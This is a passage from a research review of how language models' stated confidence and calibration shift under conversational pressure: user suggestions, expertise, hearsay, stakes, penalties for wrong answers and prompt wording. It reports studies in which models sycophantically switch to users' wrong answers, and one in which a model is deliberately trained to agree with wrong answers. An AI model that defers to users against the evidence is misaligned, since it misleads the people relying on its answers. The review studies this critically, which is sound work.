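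Seo and colleagues measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer. On the hardest questions, a wrong suggestion raised confidence nearly as much as a correct one (by 0.062 and 0.076, which correspond to token probabilities about 6% and 8% higher). On the easiest questions, both kinds of suggestion lowered it slightly. The rise after wrong suggestions is a warning sign, but the study didn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it can't show how much calibration suffered.

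*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions about medicine, economics and business. After the model had chosen one of four options, the user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and the model could keep its choice or switch. Models switched more often when the user appeared to be an expert. Seo and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because they asked about simple facts with one verifiable answer, whereas a model has more reason to follow a doctor's suggestion about a difficult diagnosis. The users in their experiment also made their suggestion before the model had answered.

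Guo, Yan and colleagues measured uncertainty beforehand by asking most models each question 100 times. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong suggestion, averaged over all seven:

| Questions | All samples had agreed | Samples had differed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% |
| Economics | 10% | 38% |
| Business | 16% | 30% |

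Uncertain models switched to the suggested answer more often, as Huang and Zhang found with moral dilemmas. But on diagnosis, models switched 29% of the time even when all their sampled answers had agreed, which counts as 100% confidence by that measure. The experiment didn't measure confidence again after the suggestion, so it can't show whether models that switched were as sure of the new answer as of the old one.

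*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compared pairs of prompts that pushed a model towards opposite conclusions on moral disputes, debate questions and the quality of written answers. Six models generally agreed with the user more when the user sounded more certain, but on the debate questions, a user who sounded certain tended to push Claude Haiku 4.5 the other way. None of these questions has an agreed right answer, so the experiment can measure only agreement, not calibration.

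### Who holds the opinion

A model may have good reason to give weight to an opinion, so Atwell and colleagues compared the user's opinion with the same opinion held by someone else. They asked models for the probability of an outcome using three prompts: one with no opinion, one in which a named third party believed the outcome would happen, and one with "I believe" in place of the name. The models' stated probabilities moved further towards the user's belief than towards the third party's. The difference was equivalent to a move from 50% to 52% for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 50% to 65% for Llama 3.2 3B. The user's opinion is no better as evidence than the other person's, so this extra movement looks more like sycophancy than reasoning.

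Averages again hid some of the effect. When the prompt included the user's opinion, GPT-4o mini's typical error relative to Bayes' rule fell by only 0.012 over all cases. It rose by 0.097 where the model had already overreacted to the evidence and moved further in the same direction, and fell by 0.104 where the model had underreacted. Part of this contrast is true by definition, since moving further after overreacting has to increase the error.

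Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, studied whether models give less weight to second-hand information. A model reads a description of a scene and estimates the probability of a hypothesis about it. In separate requests, it estimates the probability again with one added sentence, which human annotators had labelled as making the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water festival nearby would make rain less likely. The prompt introduces the added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

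The table shows how many percentage points the models' estimates moved in the direction that the annotators had marked, and how often they moved the opposite way:

| Model | Movement for facts | Movement for hearsay | Opposite moves for facts | Opposite moves for hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 15% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9% | 12% |

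Hearsay had clearly less effect than fact in 13 of 15 cases across all models and settings, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Some reduction is reasonable because an anonymous speaker may be wrong. But that doubt should only shrink the movement, so the additional moves in the opposite direction are harder to defend.

The discount was also uneven. OLMo-2 raised its estimate by 14.4 points for supporting facts and by only 4.7 points for supporting hearsay, but lowered it by about 26 points for opposing information of either kind. GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted opposing hearsay. Jhang looked at these patterns only after seeing the main results, so they need confirmation. The study measures confidence rather than changed answers, but nobody knows the true probabilities of the hypotheses. The results can therefore show that wording changes confidence, but not whether the models were better calibrated with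 one wording than with the other.

A study that did measure calibration found something that simple deference wouldn't predict. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own message or in the user's, and the model then rated how likely it was to be correct. A model that deferred to users would give their answers higher ratings, but all six gave higher ratings to answers that appeared to be their own:

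| Confidence signal | Extra confidence in the model's own answer | Extra ECE for the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

This agrees with what Kumaran and colleagues found when they showed models their own earlier choices. It may also help explain why "we think" was so effective, since that wording attributes the wrong answer partly to the model. Seo and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the model treats "we" as the start of a scenario and continues it.

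The lower ECE for users' answers could come from the experiment's design rather than from better judgement by the models. The researchers presented all four options in turn as the user's answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any reduction in confidence reduced ECE. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its own answers and 72% in a user's. If 25% of the answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 65 points to 47. If 85% are right, the gap grows from 5 points to 13, because the model is underconfident in the user's answers. Real users' accuracy could fall anywhere between these cases.

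### Praise for the model

No published experiment seems to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy after the user has praised it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) examines the reverse, excessive praise that models give to users. The closest result on confidence is in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their token probabilities. Compliments might have the same effect, in which case a flattered model would sound more confident without being right more often.

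Such a test should separate compliments to the model from praise for a particular answer. "You're so good at this", written before the question, gives no information about whether the answer will be right, so if accuracy stays the same, confidence should too. "Great answer!" is a form of agreement, and it is evidence that the answer is right if users praise right answers more often than wrong ones.

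Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and users praise half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, they praise 40 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so a praised answer has an 89% chance of being right. A model that stays 80% confident after praise would be underconfident by nine points. As with objections, the model would look calibrated in an experiment that gave every answer the same response.

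Agreement caused little overreaction in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Tran, but neither included compliments.

### Neutral follow-up questions

A conversation might also affect confidence when the user expresses no opinion. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models a question and then sent four neutral requests, such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?" In a control condition, the models answered the original question five times in separate chats.

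Over the five turns, average stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where confidence fell by 9.4 points. No model's confidence changed on factual questions. The follow-up condition had only 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended, so a few unusual answers could have produced the result.

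The calibration figures are even less reliable. GPT-5.2's ECE over the five turns was 0.36, 0.20, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.63, and there is no obvious reason for the swings. In the control condition, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.33 in the first chat to 0.005 in the second and stayed there. Separate chats can't influence one another, and Gemini's confidence hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is something in the scoring. A nearly certain model would get an ECE of about 0.33 if all five open-ended answers were scored as wrong and the other ten as right. A change in how those five answers were scored could therefore produce the same fall that Harshavardhan interprets as a natural improvement that continued conversation prevents.

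The study is therefore only tentative evidence that different models' confidence may drift in different directions when they are asked the same neutral questions. A larger study with clearly scorable answers could check this.

### Training a model to agree

The experiments described so far change the prompt but not the model. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, instead tried to train a model to be more sycophantic and then measured its calibration. During training, Sahoo showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 for agreeing with them, −1 for contradicting them and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo trained a comparison model on trivia questions with correct answers.

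Sahoo tested all versions on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using the token probabilities of the answer letters as confidence:

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

Despite the word "collapse" in the title, ECE rose by only 0.006 compared with the original model, and chance could easily explain a difference of that size (p = 0.38). After recalibration, ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the comparison model and 0.060 for the original. The gap of 0.005 between the first two is too small to support Sahoo's view that it reflects damage recalibration couldn't repair, given that the sycophantic model also did better than the original.

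Training can damage calibration on plain questions much more than this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that ECE was 0.13 higher afterwards on average, even without the chat format. Sahoo's experiment may have shown no clear effect because a sycophantic reward does little harm, or because the training was too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, but Sahoo doesn't report in the main text how often it did so afterwards.

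The training rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers in the prompt, but the test questions contained no suggestions from a user, so the test also left out the situation in which harm is most likely. If the training made the model overconfident by 30 points whenever a user stated a wrong view, and changed nothing else, its ECE on these 1,000 questions would still be 0.097. To detect such damage, researchers would need to ask both the original and the trained model every question twice, once alone and once with a user's wrong suggestion, and check whether the suggestion worsens calibration more in the trained model.

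## Controlled experiments: stated stakes, penalties and risk

A user who writes "my job depends on this" raises the cost of a mistake. Unlike a user who objects or suggests an answer, they give the model no evidence about what the answer is. If accuracy stays the same, confidence should too. What should change is the decision to answer. A guess with a 70% chance of being right is welcome in a pub quiz, but for a drug dose "I don't know" is usually better. (Confidence may rightly rise if higher stakes make the model check its work and get more answers right.)

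### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, which is zero or more if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. At 80% confidence, answering scores 0.6 points on average if the penalty is 1, but −1.2 points if it is 10.

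Researchers write the rule in several ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer and subtracts τ for a wrong one, so the threshold is τ. Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that tests rewarding only accuracy encourage guessing, proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, which makes the threshold t.

In an emergency, not answering can also do harm, so higher stakes don't always justify more caution. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining is worth γ points, a model should answer when its confidence is above (λ + γ) / (1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses 10 points and abstaining loses 5, this threshold is about 0.45.

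The rule also works only as well as the confidence it uses. Take the model from the beginning of this reference, which answered ten questions and got six right. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the model should answer only the four questions on which its confidence was 0.85 or higher. Its confidence implies an expected gain of 2 points, but one of the four answers is wrong, so it loses 1 point overall. That is better than losing 10 points by answering every question, but worse than answering none, which would score 0.

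Those four answers have an average confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for all ten, although the confidence in each answer is unchanged. Abstention can therefore change a model's average confidence and ECE just by changing which answers are counted. To avoid this, researchers also need the model's best guess and confidence for the questions it declined.

### RiskEval: steady confidence and unchanged decisions

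*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a set-up called RiskEval to test whether models follow the rule. The prompt stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with penalties of up to 100, and asked for an answer with a confidence figure, but didn't mention the threshold. The ten models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two models that reason at length before answering. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

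Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model's average confidence and ECE at penalties of 10 or more were within 0.02 of their averages over all penalties. The overall averages include the high penalties, which brings the figures closer together, but Wang and colleagues also found flat curves when they plotted each penalty separately. Accuracy didn't change much either, so the steady confidence was appropriate.

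The models should have abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they went on answering almost everything, even when abstaining was the better choice for most questions. On GPQA at penalties of 10 or more, the confidence threshold for answering was at least 91%, but GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 68%. Its decisions matched what the threshold implied for its own stated confidence in only 0.5% of cases.

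The table shows scores for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Each score is the model's average points divided by 1 + λ, so a model that always abstains scores 0, and one that always answers scores its accuracy minus the threshold. For the last column, the researchers themselves applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, rule applied from outside |
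|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models. Each model's overconfidence stayed about the same whatever the penalty, so all ten would have passed a test that checked only whether stakes changed their confidence.

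Applying the rule from outside improved the scores by 0.31 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence often contains useful information that the models don't use. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence for this, because all ten scores were still below zero and abstaining from every question, regardless of confidence, would have scored higher. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the rule made it abstain nearly every time.

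Results on the other questions were more mixed. On GPQA, the rule improved every model's score averaged over all penalties, for example from 0.25 to 0.32 for GPT-5 mini. But at penalties of 10 or more, no model scored above 0.007 even with the rule. On school mathematics, where errors were rare, the rule raised scores by at most 0.02. It slightly lowered the score of GPT-5 nano, which was underconfident and so withheld right answers.

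The prompt may have contributed to the lack of abstention, since it also included an instruction to provide the best answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second version with an instruction for the models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. This changed almost nothing, although the second version still included the request for a best answer.

### The offer to abstain and the size of the penalty

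The way a prompt offers abstention can affect how often a model abstains far more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions, using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Some prompts included an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

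A researcher who tested a single threshold could therefore have found these models reckless without the line and cautious with it, but neither result would show whether they took the threshold into account. The extra abstention was also poorly judged. With the line and a threshold of 50%, the models answered only 7% of the questions on average. When Moon instead applied the threshold from outside to recalibrated P(True), the models answered 46% and got 71% of those right. However, this recalibration used the test questions' own labels. After recalibration on the trivia questions alone, applying a 75% threshold in this way to questions about less well-known subjects did worse than always abstaining.

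The models may have lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy. To check, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, along with the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

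There is also good evidence that confidence can drive abstention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded its token-probability confidence. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain, warned that some might have no correct answer, and said it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers also altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity to resemble states of low or high confidence. The model abstained 67% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% of the time with the strongest push towards high.

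Kumaran, Daw and colleagues stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and found that models abstained more as the threshold rose. But Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time with the wording that worked for GPT-4o until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o's abstention was also far from what the stated threshold required. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

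Bets also turn confidence into a decision. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their predictions. Predictions with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those with small bets were right much less often. The currency had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues stated the threshold, whereas the models in RiskEval had to derive it from the penalty. This can't fully explain the different results, because Moon also stated the threshold and the small models still ignored it. Training may also play a part. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that leading models barely responded to penalties stated in the prompt, but that training with a penalty for wrong answers produced models whose abstention suited that penalty. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model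 trained to handle several.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most of these scoring rules penalize mistakes. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also promised the model points for saying "I don't know". Their prompt combined a request for stated confidence, a list of payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. By the formula above, these payoffs imply a threshold of 0.7.

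After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. On questions about mostly obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 97% with a plain prompt and got 53% of those wrong. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It abstained selectively, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

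Zong and colleagues then made each payoff in turn 100 times larger, apparently in a version without the principles:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 6% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 9% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

With GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made no noticeable difference, in line with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining did make a difference, although the model still gave two thirds of its right answers when it should have given none. Stated rewards can therefore lead to sensible abstention, but GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating a threshold from them.

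The comparison with simpler methods is less clear. Zong and colleagues measured how well abstention separated wrong answers from right ones, and report an average improvement of 28.7% over choosing the same number of answers to withhold by stated confidence. That average combines results that were 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% better for a small Llama model. Under another simple method, asking the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, the Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions.

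Adding the payoffs also lowered GPT-5 mini's ECE over all questions from 0.17 to 0.10. That figure includes the best guesses, which the model rated after it had declined to answer. Many had a stated confidence between 10% and 40%, and most were wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking about confidence after an abstention rather than from the payoffs, so the result may not be an exception to the steady confidence reported in RiskEval.

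### Different words and different evidence

In other experiments, a change of wording had a large effect on the model's advice, or a change in the available answers had too little effect on its confidence. These results don't contradict RiskEval, because the researchers varied different things:

| What changed | What confidence should do | What the decision or advice should do | What the researchers measured |
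|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | Stay the same | Change | Confidence, accuracy, decisions |
| The same probability, worded as a gain or a loss | Stay the same | Stay the same | Advice, self-rated confidence |
| The right option is missing | Fall for the options that remain | Change to abstaining | Confidence, accuracy, decisions |
| The user expresses an emotion | Stay the same if accuracy does | Usually stay the same | Accuracy |

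Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, studied the second case. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and asked seven models whether the person should go ahead. One version might give a 60% chance of success (the gain wording) and another a 40% chance of not succeeding (the loss wording). The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording.

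The models also rated their confidence in the advice 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale with the loss wording, perhaps because they were more likely to commit to a recommendation. Human readers noticed no significant difference in how certain the responses sounded. The scenarios had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show which wording led to better advice or better calibration.

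In a smaller follow-up with three models, Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that recommendations differed between the two wordings in 34% of comparisons, compared with only 7% when they repeated an identical prompt. When prompts stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the difference between wordings fell to 7% as well.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, changed the wording in one experiment and the available answers in another. They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance examinations. First they added warnings of increasing strength that clinical details might be missing, although they had removed nothing. Then they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as correct. The table shows stated confidence and accuracy:

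| Model | No warning | Strongest warning | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% / 83% | 80% / 84% | 69% / 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% / 78% | 90% / 80% | 86% / 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% / 71% | 86% / 68% | 87% / 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% / 75% | 90% / 75% | 97% / 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% / 50% | 97% / 50% | 100% / 24% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues count the steady confidence in the first experiment as a failure to recognise uncertainty. A model that treated the warnings as accurate should have become less confident. But the questions were complete and accuracy hardly changed, so a drop in confidence would have worsened the calibration of GPT-5, which was already slightly underconfident. The other four models were overconfident throughout.

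The second experiment is stronger evidence of a problem. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.04 on the original questions and 0.60 when the right option was missing, because its confidence fell by only 12 points while its accuracy fell by 64. The replacement option, "insufficient information", probably made the task harder than necessary. The question still contained all its clinical details, so a model that could identify the missing answer might reasonably have rejected that option. "None of the above" would have been fairer, but the choice of replacement doesn't justify high confidence in one of the wrong options.

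Emotional language is closer to what users write when something important is at stake. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six test sets. For fear, one such sentence was "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here." The added sentence usually changed accuracy little. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered it. On school mathematics, the emotional sentence changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points for any of four models, wherever it appeared in the prompt. On medical questions, stronger wording, such as "extremely afraid" instead of "afraid", made little difference.

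These results agree with those of Seo and colleagues, who varied how users worded a suggested answer and found that implied stakes had a small effect. Zhao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiment wouldn't have detected it if a frightened user's message had raised a model's stated confidence from 80% to 95%.

Stakes may also affect how cautious a reply sounds. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared prompts that praised caution with prompts that praised competence, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of its replies when the prompt praised caution and in 4% when it praised competence. Accuracy was the same under both prompts in one setting and 12.5 points higher with praise for caution in the other, a difference of only three answers because each condition had 24 runs.

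Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, changed a model's tone without changing the prompt. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes questions and calculated the average difference between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activity on low-stakes questions made its replies more cautious, and subtracting it on high-stakes questions made them more direct. They judged tone from the text and didn't measure accuracy or calibration. Their published examples are also hard to interpret, because in one of them the more cautious reply discusses buying a laptop when the question is whether to go for a walk or do some stretching.

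## Tests of the measurement: prompt wording and the way confidence is asked for

Calibration scores can also change with wording that gives the model no information about the user, the stakes or the answer. This affects every experiment on conversational conditions, because a message such as "Are you sure?" both expresses doubt and changes the text before the next answer. To attribute a change in ECE to the doubt, researchers need to know how much ECE changes when they only rephrase a prompt or measure confidence in a different way.

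### Four prompt styles

In *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues put the same factual questions to 12 open models in four prompt styles. The zero-shot prompt asked only for a short guess. The verbalized prompt also asked for the probability that the guess was correct. The chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the few-shot prompt began with six example questions and their answers. The averages given here are for the five largest models on real search queries, with confidence taken from token probabilities. The ranking score measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and higher is better.

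| Prompt style | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Verbalized | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Chain of thought | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Few-shot | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The few-shot prompt had by far the lowest ECE and also the worst ranking. Part of its advantage in ECE probably comes from accuracy, which was generally highest with examples, since more right answers reduce the error of an overconfident model. In another combination of model and dataset, the few-shot prompt had a higher ECE than the zero-shot one (0.42 versus 0.30). *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judgments about cause and effect. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of a small Gemma model's stated confidence on three datasets but didn't consistently improve its AUROC.

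Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict, from a question and an answer, whether the answer was correct. For Gemma 2 27B, one version of this method had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.12 in all four prompt styles, compared with 0.24 to 0.45 for the raw token probabilities. They compared methods within each style, so the result shows that the method can work with each style, but not that a correction fitted to one would work with another.

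### The same answer in different contexts

A new prompt usually changes the model's answers as well as its confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, separated the two effects. They asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a guess and a probability on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. They kept each guess, its stated probability and its label (right or wrong) fixed, and calculated the token probability of the guess after different texts. The original context was the full instruction that had produced the guess, and the bare context was only the question and the word "Answer:".

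| Average over 20 combinations | Token probability, bare | Token probability, original | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The bare and original contexts have equal ECEs for token probability, but their errors are mostly in opposite directions. In the bare context, average confidence was 0.15, and the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the original context, average confidence was 0.73, and they were overconfident in all 20. Which context looks better therefore depends on accuracy. If a model gets 30% of the questions right, an average confidence of 0.15 is 15 points too low and 0.73 is 43 points too high. At 70% accuracy, the errors are 55 points and 3 points.

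Kim and Kang focused mainly on the ECE gap, the ECE of stated confidence minus that of token probabilities. Researchers use this comparison to decide which signal to trust. Changing the context moved the gap by 0.29 on average, nearly as much as the gap's average size in the bare context (0.30). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which signal was better calibrated. AUROC also changed, which shows that the context altered how confidence ranked the answers, an effect that no rescaling of confidence could produce.

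Most of the shift in the ECE gap came from adding an instruction to give just a short guess, which changed the gap by 0.18. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed it by only 0.03 on average. Neither version included a request for a confidence figure, so a paper that describes its method only as reading token probabilities without asking for confidence leaves out prompt wording that can affect the result.

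Kim and Kang also varied other parts of the procedure. The table shows the average change in the ECE gap from each:

| What changed | Bare context | Original context |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match required for a correct answer | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Probability of the reference answer used instead of the model's own | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| First token used instead of the geometric mean | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Different ECE estimator | up to 0.03 | up to 0.01 |

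The mistake in the second row is easy to make. A researcher calculates the probability of the dataset's reference answer, but the label records whether the model's own answer was right. This can make the token probabilities look more informative than they are. In the original context, it raised their average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, because a model tends to give the reference answer a high probability when its own answer is right.

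The choice of ECE estimator mattered least, although it gets much attention in the statistical literature. Kim and Kang found 8 combinations in which the better signal changed with the context, whether they used 5 bins or 50. Binning can still matter for a single ECE from a small sample, but here it affected both signals in much the same way.

They also ran the transfer test missing from the study of prompt styles. In the bare context, a Platt curve fitted in that context gave a Brier score of 0.20, while one fitted in the original context gave about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. In the original context, switching to the curve from the bare context raised the score from 0.17 to 0.22. The questions and answers were identical in both contexts, so changing the instruction was enough to make the recalibration worse.

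Zhang and colleagues found that the ECE of second replies, given after pushback, fell from 26% to 8% when they measured token probabilities with only the original question as context, without the rest of the conversation. But Kim and Kang found that models gave an answer a higher probability in the context that had produced it. In that context, its token probability was 0.19 higher than that of the answer the same model gave under another prompt. With the bare context, the two probabilities were almost equal. Some of the fall from 26% to 8% may therefore come from removing the text that had produced the answer, regardless of what the user said in it. A control conversation with a neutral second message would show how much.

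This problem is smaller in experiments that use lettered options. There, the context changed the ECE gap by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but by 0.15 and 0.34 for the fifth. Using a larger model does not avoid the problem, since the shift was at least as large in four open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or multi-turn conversations.

### Reading the answer and the number

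Errors can also enter before anyone calculates ECE. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* audited 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, with five prompt variants per task. Its main results on confidence come from five chat-tuned models.

In one variant, these models had to reason step by step about science questions. The scoring program took the first character of each reply as the chosen option, but the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, and four of the five models scored below random guessing. Two better ways of extracting answers from the same reasoning gave accuracies of 76% and 81%. The faulty program would have made a model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence look overconfident by 66 points.

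Measured calibration also depended on how token-probability confidence was defined. Suppose a model gives the letter "B" a probability of 0.3 as its first token, the other options 0.1 in total, and words that might begin a sentence the remaining 0.6. Its confidence in B is 0.3 by the raw definition, but 0.75 if we count only the probability assigned to the options. Papers report both versions simply as ECE. Over 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, the two definitions gave ECEs that differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, one was 0.89 and the other 0.07.

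When a model is asked to state its confidence, the scoring program has to find a number in the reply. On questions about the sentiment of film reviews, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in at least 94% of its replies with three of the prompt variants, but in only 0.2% (one reply out of 500) with another. A reader would not know that an ECE had been calculated from so few replies unless the researcher also reported how many were left out.

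The choice between the two signals even changed how the models compared with each other. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4 mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
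| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Phi-4 mini ranked third by token probability and first by stated confidence, while Mistral ranked second and fourth, respectively. But all five models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and they were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. The error changed by less than ten points for four of the five. On easier tasks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability.

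The scale can also matter. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three numbers made up 78% to 92% of models' answers on the usual 0–100 scale. A 0–20 scale gave confidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones more efficiently. If a model uses only a few numbers, a small real change in confidence after a user's message may leave the stated figure unchanged or make it jump to the next of those numbers.

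### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

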